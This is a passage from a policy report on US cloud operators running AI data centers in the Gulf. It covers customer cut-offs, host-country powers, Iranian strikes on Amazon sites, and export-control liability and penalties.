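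Microsoft reached this decision without opening the unit's files. Smith writes in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company searched its own financial statements, internal documents and messages, and found evidence that the unit used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. Microsoft had known how much storage the unit was using, but apparently learned what was in it from the Guardian. Smith thanked the newspaper for its reporting, which drew on sources with information that Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments.

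Microsoft cut the unit off 50 days after the first report. The unit appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the Guardian's article, and intelligence sources said it planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system*. By the time of the cut-off, Microsoft could stop the unit from using its services again but probably no longer had the data.

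#### Nayara Energy

Microsoft moved much faster against Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner in which the Russian state oil company Rosneft owns 49.13 percent. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on July 18, 2025. Rediff (2025) dates the cut-off to July 28, ten days later. The Delhi High Court took up Nayara's complaint the same day, so the cut-off may have begun a little earlier.

No public account mentions an order to Microsoft to suspend services to Nayara. The company seems to have decided for itself that the EU sanctions required it to do so, although it is American and Nayara is Indian. Nayara argued that neither Indian nor US law justified the suspension, according to Outlook Business's *Microsoft Suspends Services to Russia-Backed Nayara, Firm Turns to India's Rediff*.

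Nayara's employees lost Outlook email and Teams messaging. According to The Week's *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court* (2025), the company also complained that it could not reach its own data, even though it had paid for its licenses in full. It sued for breach of contract and turned to Rediff, an Indian internet company, for temporary email.

Microsoft restored all of Nayara's services at 10 a.m. on July 30, before the court heard the case. Thyagarajan reports in *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored* that Nayara then dropped its petition. The court allowed Nayara to return if the problem recurred.

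The operator was able to revoke access, and a large company lost its email and files. The cut-off lasted about two days once the customer went to a local court. A US operator that cuts off a tenant in Abu Dhabi or Riyadh might meet similar resistance, though it would have a stronger legal case if US export law required the cut-off.

#### The prosecutor's email

President Trump imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court (ICC), on February 6, 2025. American companies may not provide services to a person under such sanctions and risk civil and criminal penalties if they do (Opinio Juris, *Artificial Sanctions*, 2025). Khan lost his Microsoft email account within 14 weeks of being sanctioned. The exact date is not public, but *Trump's sanctions on ICC prosecutor have halted tribunal's work* (Quell, Associated Press, 2025) reported the loss on May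 15.

Accounts differ on who disconnected Khan. Court staff told the Associated Press that Microsoft had canceled the account. Microsoft acknowledged being in touch with the court since February about the process that led to the "disconnection" of an official, but said it had never stopped serving the ICC as a whole. In February 2026 Milward told the British Parliament that the court, not Microsoft, had made the decision. Microsoft later apologized for an "inaccuracy" in its testimony and asked Parliament to correct it, according to a Register story carried by Ground News, *Microsoft Throws Spox Under the Bus in ICC Email Flap*. The correction makes the staff's account seem more likely.

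The dispute was possible partly because a customer's administrator can normally remove one of its own users, and the operator can also cut off that user's access. Outsiders cannot tell which of them did so unless one publishes its records.

Khan moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss email service. The court decided to replace Microsoft's software with openDesk, an open-source alternative, according to Scottish Legal News' *ICC to ditch Microsoft following US sanctions*. Microsoft thus lost a much larger customer partly because Khan lost his account. An operator considering a cut-off in the Gulf faces the same risk.

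### A tenant with 5,000 chips

Suppose a Singaporean company rents 5,000 GB300 processors for three months from a US operator in Abu Dhabi. The company says it will run a customer service chatbot, but a Chinese AI developer owns the company through a chain of other companies and wants to train a new language model. The rented chips have 25 times BIS's computing power threshold, so the operator would need a license to serve this tenant if it knew who the owner was.

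#### At signing

The operator knows the tenant's name, its bank, its stated plans and the size of the order. An order of 5,000 GB300s would fill about 70 racks, and all of Microsoft's 2025 licenses for the UAE covered only about 5,000 to 7,600 GB300s. For an order this large, sales staff and managers would certainly deal with the tenant in person.

This is the operator's best chance to prevent the training. It can demand proof of ownership, ask who the chatbot's customers are and refuse the order if the answers are poor, without having to prove that the tenant has done anything wrong. If the tenant came through a reseller, the operator might have seen none of this information, and the reseller would have risked losing its commission by asking for it.

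#### On day one

When the tenant starts training, its machines draw a steady 10 to 12.5 megawatts and exchange large amounts of data with one another but little with the internet. A chatbot's workload would normally rise and fall over the day with its users' activity. An operator that compared the job with the tenant's stated plans could notice the mismatch within a day, without reading anything on the machines.

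The mismatch would justify a question, but perhaps not a shutdown. The tenant could reply that it was adapting a model for its chatbot before opening the service, which would be normal. If it had said from the start that it wanted to train a model for Singaporean banks, there would be no mismatch. The operator still wouldn't know about the Chinese owner.

The operator has little time to find out whether a customer is training a large model. Training DeepSeek's V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on chips as fast as an H100. A GB300 is about 2.5 times as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, so at that ratio the same training would take about 1.1 million chip-hours.

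- 2.8 million ÷ 2.5 ≈ 1.1 million GB300 chip-hours
- 1.1 million ÷ 5,000 chips ≈ 220 hours, or about nine days

The tenant could therefore train a model on the scale of V3 in the second week of its contract if it used the chips as efficiently as DeepSeek did. V3 has 671 billion weights, which take up about 670 gigabytes at 8 bits each. The tenant could download them in nine minutes over a connection of 10 gigabits per second. The operator meters outgoing data, but a transfer of that size would be unremarkable for such a large customer.

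#### In week four

By the end of the fourth week, the tenant has used 3.36 million chip-hours, enough to train V3 three times. At 34 percent of the chips' capacity, that is about 10^25 operations, a tenth of the executive order's old reporting threshold. The operator has a month of power readings, logins and payments, and can be almost certain that the tenant has been training a large model. It may also have noticed that no customers are using the supposed chatbot.

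The operator still has no technical evidence of who owns the tenant. Evidence of ownership would more likely come from outside, for example from BIS, a bank or a journalist. Such a tip makes the operator's records much more useful, because the operator can then search them for payments from the Chinese parent company or logins consistent with the tip.

To stop the run without losing the model or the evidence, the operator would probably:

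1. block outgoing data, so that the tenant cannot copy its latest results;
2. suspend the tenant's accounts and any access keys its programs use;
3. take back the machines or switch them off, since suspending the accounts may leave the training running;
4. keep the stored data and the logs, and lock the storage if it holds the keys.

All of this should take minutes, or at most a few hours if staff have to work on the racks. The decision is likely to take longer. Microsoft announced the cut-off 41 days after it opened its review of the Israeli unit, and a review that slow would give this tenant time for four training runs on the scale of V3. The operator could shorten the delay by including in the contract a right to suspend service on suspicion, and by slowing the job on the first day that the signals don't match the stated purpose.

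## What power does the host country keep, and what does it give up?

The UAE government can cut off a US operator in Abu Dhabi about as quickly as the operator can cut off a tenant, which takes minutes. The government controls the land, the electricity and the border, and the operator's local staff live under UAE law.

The host country and the United States both have a recognized legal claim to such a site. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) explains that under international law, a state can claim jurisdiction over what happens on its territory and over its nationals abroad, including companies. Microsoft's servers in Abu Dhabi therefore fall under Emirati law because of where they are and under US law because of who runs them. The paper adds that a legal claim does not guarantee control, which also depends on enforcement power and on whether the company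 cooperates. The host has most of the enforcement power at the site itself.

### What the host can do to a US-operated site

The table lists the host's main powers and how the operator could respond to each. Much of it is inference, because no host government is known to have taken over a US-operated AI data center.

| What the host can do | How the operator can reply | What the host still holds |
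|---|---|---|
| Cut the power or lock the building | Use backup generators for a while; move customers to sites abroad | Idle servers with encrypted drives |
| Order the operator to hand over data or keep serving a customer | Appeal, comply, or show that it cannot read the data | Anything the operator is able to produce; the power to fine it |
| Require data to stay in the country | Store it locally, or withhold some services | A local copy, though not always the key to it |
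| Refuse visas, or put pressure on local staff | Run the software from abroad | Control over who can repair or replace machines |
| Seize the site | Switch the machines off remotely; destroy keys; stop updates and spare parts | The hardware, and any data or weights it can still decrypt |

UAE authorities cut the power to Amazon data centers during a fire in March 2026, according to a Reuters report in Tuoi Tre News, *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*. That was an emergency, but they could do the same in a dispute. A host government that is close to the landlord could also act less openly, through the lease. If Khazna, Microsoft's landlord, accused it of breaking the lease, Microsoft would have to fight a commercial case, and Washington would find it harder to treat the matter as a hostile act.

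Governments routinely use legal orders against cloud companies. Google's representative told a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026 that the company receives nearly 15,000 requests a year in France and answers about 80 percent of them (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026). The rest fail for ordinary reasons, such as a closed account or a badly worded request. Courts can also pressure an operator to keep serving a customer, as Microsoft found in India with Nayara.

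A host can shut American companies out of some work. France has a security certificate for sensitive data, SecNumCloud, and Google's representative said an American-owned company cannot obtain it. France can exclude these companies because it has cloud companies of its own. A Gulf state that wanted to do the same would have fewer local firms to turn to.

Control over visas matters especially in the UAE, which relies heavily on foreign workers. Around 15 percent of its AI talent was educated in the country, compared with over 50 percent in Saudi Arabia, according to a workforce estimate in Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). An operator can create accounts and assign machines from Seattle, but it needs people in Abu Dhabi to replace a failed server. If the UAE stopped renewing their visas, the site would keep running but slowly lose capacity.

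### What a seizure would yield

A host government that seized a data center would gain the most from its hardware. The operator can switch off its servers remotely, but a government that holds the building can turn them back on, wipe the drives and install its own software. Nvidia's chips generally do not need the cloud company's permission to run. Machines Amazon designed for its own cloud, including its Trainium chips, would probably be harder to use without Amazon's help. In either case, the new owner would lack official spare parts and support, and the chips would fall behind newer models within a few years.

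A seizure would also end most hope of further shipments, which is probably the host's main reason not to try it, at least while most of its planned campus is unbuilt. US export law might deter the UAE less than one would expect, because UAE government agencies are on the July 2026 list of approved recipients. A ministry that took over Oracle's chips might therefore not need a US license to have them. BIS almost certainly did not have confiscation in mind, and it could remove the agencies from the list. Saudi Arabia has no such list, so the same transfer there would need a license.

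Much of the data belongs to the host's own ministries, banks and hospitals. The operator could make it unreadable by destroying the encryption keys, but that would hurt its own customers. The host would gain little by seizing its own institutions' data, though it might want to read what a private company or a foreign customer had stored.

An American AI developer would probably worry most about its model weights. It would lose almost nothing if the operator destroyed the encryption key to the copy in Abu Dhabi, because it keeps the original in the United States. But while a model is in use, its weights have to be in the machine's memory, where an intruder may be able to read them unless confidential computing protects them.

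A well-prepared host would therefore cut the site's network links first and keep the power on. The operator's shutdown command would not reach the machines, and the host's engineers would have time to work on them while they were running. To prevent this, the operator could set the machines to lock themselves when they lose contact with headquarters. But then a damaged undersea cable could also shut down the country's AI services, and the host would be right to object.

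### What the host gives up

*AI Compute Sovereignty*, by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, divides a country's control over AI computing into three levels: how much of the computing is on its territory, which country's companies own the data centers, and which country's companies supply the chips. A Microsoft site in Abu Dhabi gives the UAE only the first level. If the Emirati company G42 owns and runs the site, the UAE has the second level as well, but the chips still come from an American company.

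ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that the same researchers counted the AI sites of nine large American, Chinese and European cloud companies and found AI chips in 132 cloud regions in 33 countries. If sovereignty requires a domestically owned cloud company as well as a local site, only the United States, China and a handful of European countries qualify by this count. The count leaves out smaller local companies, so it probably understates how much domestically owned AI capacity countries like the UAE have.

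Richardson and colleagues measured the American share more broadly, using public reports on 775 data center projects outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but 48 percent of their total value. For projects with a reported AI use, the share of value was 56 percent. Combining the 48 percent with an industry estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States, they get:

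- 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

So Washington might have some legal hold over about three quarters of the world's capacity. Richardson and colleagues acknowledge that this figure is rough. They could not identify an operator for 36 percent of the value, and they stopped collecting data in 2024, before the big Gulf deals. They also counted Equinix as an American operator, although it mainly rents out space in data centers. Such a company can lock tenants out but often cannot access their data.

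#### The CLOUD Act

The clearest example of this legal control is the CLOUD Act (Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act) of March 2018. ActuIA explains that it lets US authorities demand data from companies under US jurisdiction even if the data is stored abroad. A prosecutor in New York could therefore demand that Microsoft hand over an Emirati bank's files stored in Abu Dhabi.

On June 10, 2025, the French Senate asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to US authorities without French consent. "No, I cannot guarantee it," he answered under oath, according to PPC Land. He said that Microsoft resists requests that are not well founded and tries to send the authorities to the customer instead, but that it hands over the data if a court compels it. He also said that no European company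 had been affected in recent years.

Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, faced similar questions at the National Assembly's inquiry in May 2026. She stressed that a request for the content of files needs a judge and probable cause to believe that they contain evidence of a specific, serious crime. She said that Microsoft had never handed over data from a European public administration, but that there had been one case involving a private company in the previous three years. That case is hard to reconcile with Carniaux's statement, unless the company was not European or the case came after he testified. When the inquiry's rapporteur asked whether Microsoft would have to obey once it had lost every appeal, de Bilbao did not answer yes or no, but offered to reply in writing.

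Amazon's representative said the company had never given the US government data belonging to a company or government outside the United States. He argued that a provider can only be forced to hand over data it can technically access, and that Amazon's servers are designed to prevent its staff from accessing customers' data.

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act may matter more to a Gulf government than the CLOUD Act. It lets US agencies obtain foreigners' communications through American companies without a separate warrant for each person. US intelligence agencies seem more likely than criminal prosecutors to take an interest in an Emirati ministry. US rules limit what companies may publish about these requests, so a host cannot easily learn how often they happen. Google's representative said its reports give only broad ranges, such as 0 to 500.

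#### Orders to stop

A host country that relies on AI services probably has more to fear from a US order to cut off service than from an order to hand over data. American operators have to follow US sanctions and export rules even if the host objects. At the May hearing, Google's representative confirmed that Judge Nicolas Guillou of the International Criminal Court, who is under US sanctions, could not open a private Gmail account. He lost access because of decisions he made as a judge in Europe, and no European authority could restore it.

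The host also loses some freedom to choose its partners. Under the November rule, neither Microsoft nor G42 could serve a large Chinese AI developer without a license, so the rule would still constrain the UAE if it owned the chips. But compared with G42, Microsoft has far more to lose in the United States if it breaks the rule, and the UAE government has less influence over it.

### Sovereign clouds

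Cloud companies now sell products meant to reduce this dependence. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford University survey (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), found that these products often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence on the American companies behind them.

In the mildest version, the American company still owns and runs the cloud but gives customers more control over their data. Microsoft, for example, lets them keep their encryption keys outside its cloud and revoke access at any time. If Microsoft has no key, it can give US authorities only unreadable files. This works well for stored data, but the chips need readable data to train or run a model. The customer then has to release the key to the machine and rely on confidential computing to stop the operator from reading the data, and the operator can still switch the machines off.

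Microsoft and Amazon have promised to fight any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues read such promises as an implicit admission that US jurisdiction still applies. Amazon went further in January 2026 by launching a separate European cloud with European staff and its own copy of the source code. An Amazon representative said the cloud could keep running if Europe lost its connection to the rest of the world, and that Amazon would give customers 12 months' notice before ending a service. The cloud still belongs to an American company, so a US court could test that promise.

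A local company can also run the cloud with American technology. In France, the defense company Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's software. Google has an observer seat but no vote. The project took five years to win its SecNumCloud certificate, in December 2025. Bleu, a similar venture by Orange and Capgemini, uses Microsoft's technology and was still waiting for the certificate in May 2026. Microsoft has no stake in Bleu and does not run it, but its witnesses at the 2025 Senate hearing acknowledged that a break in technology links with the United States would affect Bleu's operations, PPC Land reported.

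This last arrangement would give a Gulf host the most independence, but Washington would have to rely on the local company to keep Chinese developers out, as it does with Oracle Alloy. France can choose it freely because its chips need no license. Saudi Arabia would have to persuade BIS to license chips for a local operator, as BIS already does for Humain.

### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data center in one country under the legal control of another. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on the first one in 2017, according to Reed Smith. Estonia, which has reason to worry about a Russian attack, keeps copies of important government data in Luxembourg.

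Saudi Arabia wants to offer the idea to many countries and companies. Its telecommunications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law for comment on April 14, 2025 (Clyde & Co, *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction*, 2025). The draft has three kinds of hub. A foreign government would run a Private Hub by itself (DGA Group, *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law*, 2025). Companies would run Extended and Virtual Hubs, and foreign law would cover some or all of what those hubs host.

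Under the draft law, Saudi Arabia would give up some of its powers, chiefly court orders and data rules, to make foreign customers feel safe. Computer Weekly reported in May 2025 that analysts also saw the draft as a way to get restricted American chips into the kingdom. Several proposals for the Gulf would similarly have US law govern data at sites there, though Just Security noted in 2025 that it was unclear whether US officials had adopted the idea or local partners would accept it.

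A US data embassy in Riyadh would not remove the need for an export license, because the chips would still be in Saudi Arabia. The embassy would protect the operator against Saudi court orders, but not against a government willing to break its own law. Saudi Arabia would still supply the electricity and control the roads to the site.

The consultation on the draft closed in May 2025, but the government had not published a final text by that December, according to Introl's *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation*. Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) reported that the draft was still under review in June 2026. The final text would come into force 60 days after publication.

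### The Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centers

The host also has to defend the site, a job no contract can transfer to a cloud company. On March 1, 2026, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centers in the UAE, and debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, as RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* describes. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Uptime Institute, which studies data center reliability, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a large cloud company.

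The strikes caused structural damage and disrupted the power supply, knocking out two of the three availability zones in Amazon's UAE region. Customers lost rented servers, storage and databases. An availability zone is one or more data centers with their own power and network links, so a failure in one should leave the others running. According to *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian 2026), this backup failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once.

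Amazon first told customers that "objects" had started a fire and that restoring power would take at least a day. Within two days, by March 2, it had confirmed the drone strikes and said it expected a "prolonged" recovery, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). It also warned that conditions in the region remained unpredictable.

The attacks continued for months:

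- In early April, a strike hit an Amazon site in Bahrain. A day earlier, Iran's Revolutionary Guards had threatened Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Apple by name, as Daily Sabah's *Iran strike hits Amazon cloud facility in Bahrain* reported.
- On June 17, the United States and Iran agreed to a ceasefire, which collapsed in July.
- On July 18 and 21, Iranian forces struck Amazon's site at Askar in Bahrain, and on July 24 they fired on another at Zallaq. These dates come from a conflict monitor cited by ICT Business.

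According to w.media's *Iran targets Amazon Web Services data center in Bahrain* (2026), the Revolutionary Guards claimed to have "attacked and destroyed" the core of Amazon's infrastructure in Bahrain, but Amazon's status page did not confirm this. By then the page was of limited use for checking the claim. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported that Amazon had already listed sites as "hard down" in the spring, and that its last update still described the Bahrain region as unavailable.

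In late July, Just Security wrote that Amazon's servers in both countries had been offline since early March. That may slightly overstate the outage in the UAE, where one zone survived the first attack. It is unclear how much Amazon has restored since the summer.

An operator with sites around the world can help a host country in such a war if the host lets data leave. Amazon's representative told the French inquiry that in the first hours after Russia's 2022 invasion, the company helped Ukraine secure more than 10 petabytes of government data beyond the reach of Russian strikes. A Gulf customer whose government requires data to stay in the country would need an exemption to use this protection. Computing power is also harder to replace than data. A bank can restore its files in Frankfurt overnight, but a developer that loses 5,000 AI chips has to find 5,000 more that are not already in use.

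The operator's nationality may attract attacks. Iran treated American data centers in the Gulf as American targets and also threatened Stargate UAE, although some observers had thought that Gulf states wanted such data centers partly to secure Washington's support for their defense.

#### What the war does to the economics

The Gulf's main advantage over the United States was speed. Two of the authors of Just Security's article had built a model of data center costs, in which the UAE needed an average of about 22 months before the war to connect a 100-megawatt data center, against two years in the United States. To estimate the effect of the war, the article assumes:

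- a six-month delay in construction;
- a 10 percent rise in construction costs other than computing equipment;
- war insurance that costs 0.5 percent of the capital investment each year.

With these changes, building in the UAE would probably bring lower returns than building in the United States. The delay alone would turn a two-month lead into a four-month lag. For the first phase of Stargate UAE, a $30 billion project, insurance at that rate would cost $150 million a year.

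The article calls these assumptions relatively conservative, but they are not measurements, and a lasting peace would make them too pessimistic. Cheap energy and government money could also sustain projects that an ordinary investor would drop. Satellite images suggested in July that construction at the Stargate campus was continuing. But if returns stay low, the host will probably have to offer American operators better terms on land, power or protection to keep them building.

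## What liability does the operator accept, and to whom?

A US operator's largest liability is to the US government. BIS can fine it for an unintentional breach of export controls, prosecutors can charge it for a deliberate one, and it can lose the right to receive more chips. Customers can claim much less, because standard cloud contracts limit what the operator has to pay them. Third parties harmed by a customer's use of the chips will usually struggle to claim anything.

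### What counts as a breach of export law

The holder of an export license is responsible for meeting its conditions, except those directed at another party. Many AI servers ship to the Gulf from factories in Asia, so these shipments are reexports rather than exports from the United States. A US company can hold a reexport license as the agent of a foreign company, and under BIS's licensing rules both companies are then responsible for it. An American operator that obtains such a license for a Gulf partner could therefore be held liable for the partner's mistakes.

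BIS does not have to prove intent to impose a civil penalty. The civil provisions in BIS's *§ 764.3 Sanctions* do not mention the violator's state of mind, and a US appeals court accepted civil export penalties without proof of knowledge in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993). If a license bars Iranian engineers from a site and the operator admits one who shows a forged passport, the operator has still broken the condition, although BIS would probably be lenient. A criminal conviction requires proof that someone acted willfully, which roughly means knowing that the conduct was unlawful.

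The November rule requires a license only if the company has "knowledge" that a data center will serve a large Chinese customer, so an operator deceived by a well-disguised customer has probably not broken it. A strict license condition may not offer that protection. Amazon still needs a license for its chips in Riyadh, and if that license bans Chinese customers outright, one deceptive tenant could put Amazon in breach. In Abu Dhabi, where Amazon no longer needs a license, the same honest mistake might not be a violation.

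General Prohibition 10 of the EAR extends liability to companies that had no part in the original violation. Anyone who knows that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with an item may not buy, sell, finance, store, use or service it. An American company that runs servers for a foreign owner would fall under this prohibition if it learned that the owner had smuggled them in.

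The operator of an otherwise lawful site might be liable if whoever obtained the license lied in the application. The lie makes the license void from the day BIS issued it, so the chips arrived without a valid license. Once the operator finds out, it may not keep running them without BIS's permission.

An operator also remains liable for past breaches after its license conditions lapse. Microsoft's license conditions in the UAE probably lapsed on July 10, 2026, but BIS can still penalize the company for any breach before that date. BIS generally has five years to bring a civil case.

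### How much an operator could have to pay

BIS's *Penalties* lists the maximum civil penalty as $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The fixed amount normally rises with inflation every year. It stayed the same in 2026 because a government shutdown left no inflation figure for October 2025, according to the Office of Management and Budget's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*. The maximum criminal fine is $1 million per violation, and individuals can go to prison for up to 20 years.

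For large numbers of AI chips, twice the transaction value is by far the highest of these limits. Suppose the tenant described earlier rents 5,000 GB300 processors for 90 days and conceals its Chinese owner, but the operator knows about the owner. Assume each processor costs $50,000, including its share of the server, and rents for $5 an hour.

- Value of the hardware: 5,000 × $50,000 = $250 million, for a maximum penalty of $500 million
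- Value of the rental: 5,000 × 2,160 hours × $5 = $54 million, for a maximum penalty of $108 million

It is unclear which value BIS would use. The November rule treats the change of use as a transfer of the chips, which suggests BIS would use the value of the hardware. The operator would argue for the value of the computing time, because that is all it sold and it still has the servers.

Most violators pay less than the maximum. BIS updated its penalty guidelines in 2024 to link penalties more directly to the transaction value. If a violation is not egregious and the company reports it voluntarily, the starting point for the penalty is at most half the transaction value, which in this example would be $125 million or $27 million. But an operator that knew about the Chinese owner would have trouble arguing that its violation was not egregious.

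Several settlements give a sense of what companies pay in practice:

| Company | What it did | Settlement |
|---|---|---|
| SAP, 2021 | Let users in Iran reach its software and cloud services | More than $8 million, to several agencies |
| Microsoft, 2023 | Provided software and services to sanctioned or restricted customers, mostly in Russia and Crimea | About $3.3 million, to the Treasury Department and BIS |
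| Seagate, 2023 | Sold more than 7 million hard drives to Huawei | $300 million, to BIS |
| Cadence, 2025 | Sold chip design tools to a Chinese military university through a front | More than $140 million, with a guilty plea |
| Applied Materials, 2026 | Sent chipmaking machines to the Chinese chipmaker SMIC by way of South Korea | About $252 million, to BIS |

Microsoft's settlement is the most relevant to a US operator in the Gulf, because resellers were part of the problem. Microsoft sold through local partners in Russia and often lacked complete information about the final customers. Some staff of its Russian subsidiary also got around its screening. The Treasury Department counted 1,339 apparent violations, for which it could have demanded about $405 million. It settled for just under $3 million, partly because Microsoft had reported the violations itself.

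SAP's case involved cloud access. BIS's old view that renting out computing power is not an export did not help SAP, because US sanctions on Iran cover services as well as goods. None of these five settlements concerned AI chips in a foreign data center. BIS had no general rule against renting those chips to Chinese companies until November 2026, and export cases often take years.

The hardware cases show that BIS can demand far more than it did from Microsoft. Applied Materials paid twice the value of its shipments, the legal maximum. But even the $500 million fine in the example would be less than two days' revenue for Amazon's cloud business, which took in more than $120 billion in 2025. Fines on this scale would matter far more to a company like CoreWeave, or to the managers responsible, than to Amazon or Microsoft as a whole.

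### Losing access to chips

BIS can also cut off an operator's supply. Its strongest measure is a denial order, which bars a company from any transaction subject to the EAR. Other companies may not take part in such transactions with it either, so Nvidia could not get around the order by selling through a distributor.

A temporary denial order can last up to 180 days, and BIS can issue one without hearing the company first. After certain criminal convictions, the Commerce Secretary can deny export privileges for up to ten years and revoke existing licenses.

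These orders can halt a company's business. BIS imposed one on ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecom equipment, in April 2018, and within weeks the company announced that it had stopped its main operations. BIS lifted the order that July, after ZTE paid $1 billion and put another $400 million in escrow.

A full denial order against Microsoft or Amazon is hard to imagine because it would disrupt thousands of their customers, including American companies and US allies. BIS can issue a narrower order instead, perhaps against one subsidiary.

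In the UAE, BIS could also take an operator off its list of approved recipients. The list is part of BIS's regulations, so BIS could presumably remove a company without proving a violation. The company would then need a license for each new shipment, while competitors still on the list would not. For an operator halfway through building a large site, a year without new chips could easily cost more than a fine.

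The Defense Department and other agencies can suspend a company from government contracting for export violations. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle all sell cloud services to the US military, so the threat of suspension gives Washington leverage over them that it lacks over a purely foreign company. That leverage is limited because the military depends on these services and would have trouble replacing them quickly.

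### Who needs the license when the use changes?

When a data center starts serving large Chinese customers with chips it already has, BIS requires "the owner, operator of the overseas data center, or other party making the transfer" to get a license. In Microsoft's UAE data centers these parties may all be the same company, but in other projects they are not.

In the AI Zone in Riyadh, for instance, Humain may choose which accounts can use the site while AWS assigns the machines. If Humain admitted a large Chinese developer and AWS served it, both would have contributed to the change of use. It is unclear from BIS's wording which of them should have applied for a license. A well-drafted contract would specify who has to apply and let AWS refuse service until the license is granted.

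*BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) had already applied this idea to a narrower set of cases. It warned cloud providers that they might need a license to train AI models for Chinese companies on chips they already had, but only if they knew the model was for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The November rule drops that condition, so the license requirement applies to any large enough Chinese customer, even one training a customer service chatbot.

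According to the 2025 statement, Americans could also need permission to support such training, even if they supply no chips. Under the EAR, "US persons" include American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, and the foreign branches of US companies. An American engineer in Abu Dhabi could therefore be personally liable for helping with a military-intelligence model at an Emirati-owned data center.

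### When a customer hides its owner

Cases under the November rule will often depend on whether the operator had "knowledge". BIS can infer knowledge from a high probability, and companies may not "self-blind", as the 2025 policy statement put it, to avoid needing a license, for example by telling sales staff not to ask who owns a customer.

The operator's liability for the 5,000-chip tenant would depend largely on what it saw at signing. A two-month-old company that orders chips worth $250 million, names no customers for its chatbot and pays from an unrelated account should prompt many questions. BIS would have a fairly weak case if the operator asked them and received convincing forged documents, but a strong one if a salesperson noticed a Chinese parent company in the file and said nothing.

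Cadence's guilty plea shows that an American parent company can be held criminally liable because of what a few employees at a foreign subsidiary know. Staff at its Chinese subsidiary knew that their customer was a front for the military university and hid this from other parts of the company, including compliance staff.

Better monitoring also gives BIS more evidence to use against the operator. If the operator's systems flag a supposed chatbot as a training run on the first day and nobody follows up, the record would help BIS show that the operator avoided finding out the truth. Deliberately collecting less data to avoid this would look like self-blinding, so it is safer to make sure someone acts on the warnings.

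Even an honest operator may not be able to tell who counts as a company's owner. Lawyers have asked since 2023 whether a company can have more than one "ultimate parent company", and BIS had not answered by May 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items to Country Group*. A joint venture split equally between a Singaporean investor and a Chinese AI developer could therefore be treated as having a Chinese parent or not.

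Where an operator still needs a license, BIS can ask for more than general care. In its January 2026 rule on chips for China and Macau, BIS asked for customer screening and information on remote users. A similar requirement in Saudi Arabia would increase Amazon's risk, because a false list of users in a license application could void the whole license.

### The dispute over past deployments

BIS and some of the industry's lawyers disagree about operators that rented AI chips to Chinese companies before November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about those deployments "contestable". Wiley sides with the operators on the main point, based on BIS's old opinions that renting out computing power is not an export.

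BIS could reply that it updated those opinions in its May 2025 policy statement. That reply works if the operator knew its customer was developing weapons or working for military intelligence, but not for an ordinary commercial customer.

BIS might have a stronger argument about how the chips reached the data center. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS says the license requirement for supplying Chinese companies covers chips "for" them as well as exports "to" them. If a Malaysian company imported servers for a data center it had built for a single Chinese tenant, BIS could argue that the chips were "for" the tenant. If that argument held, the original shipment would have been illegal even if renting out the chips was legal.

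This is a guess at BIS's reasoning, but it fits another part of the guidance, where BIS let "bona fide operators" continue the "use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of chips. Those activities closely match ones that General Prohibition 10 forbids when someone knows that the chips arrived illegally. Baker McKenzie reads the passage as apparent relief from that prohibition.

The relief is limited. BIS did not define a bona fide operator, and it did not promise to ignore the original shipment. It ended the guidance by pointing readers to its procedure for voluntary self-disclosure. Baker McKenzie advised operators to recheck their obligations whenever they take on clients or add capacity.

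BIS never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. In 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS had not properly notified Congress of its non-enforcement policy. An operator that imported chips into Norway without a license was therefore relying on BIS's assurance that it would not enforce the rule. The law firm Baker McKenzie did not think the finding changed exporters' position.

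An operator with large Chinese customers needs a license by February 17, 2027, to keep serving them. Its application would presumably have to describe the customers and how many chips they use, which could help BIS investigate how the chips got abroad. Dropping the customers avoids the application but not liability for any earlier violation.

BIS's stated threat against operators that miss the deadline is "future export restrictions", so it may care more about stopping these services than punishing past ones. An operator whose earlier shipments were of doubtful legality should still talk to its lawyers before it applies.

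### What the operator owes its customers and partners

Cloud contracts protect the operator far better than its customers. The table summarizes the 2025 standard terms of the three largest American operators in the Gulf deals.

| Contract | Most the operator pays | Export rules | When it may suspend service | Government action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Customer Agreement | Fees for the service in the previous 12 months | Customer must follow US export rules | During a material breach | Not liable for government acts that affect delivery |
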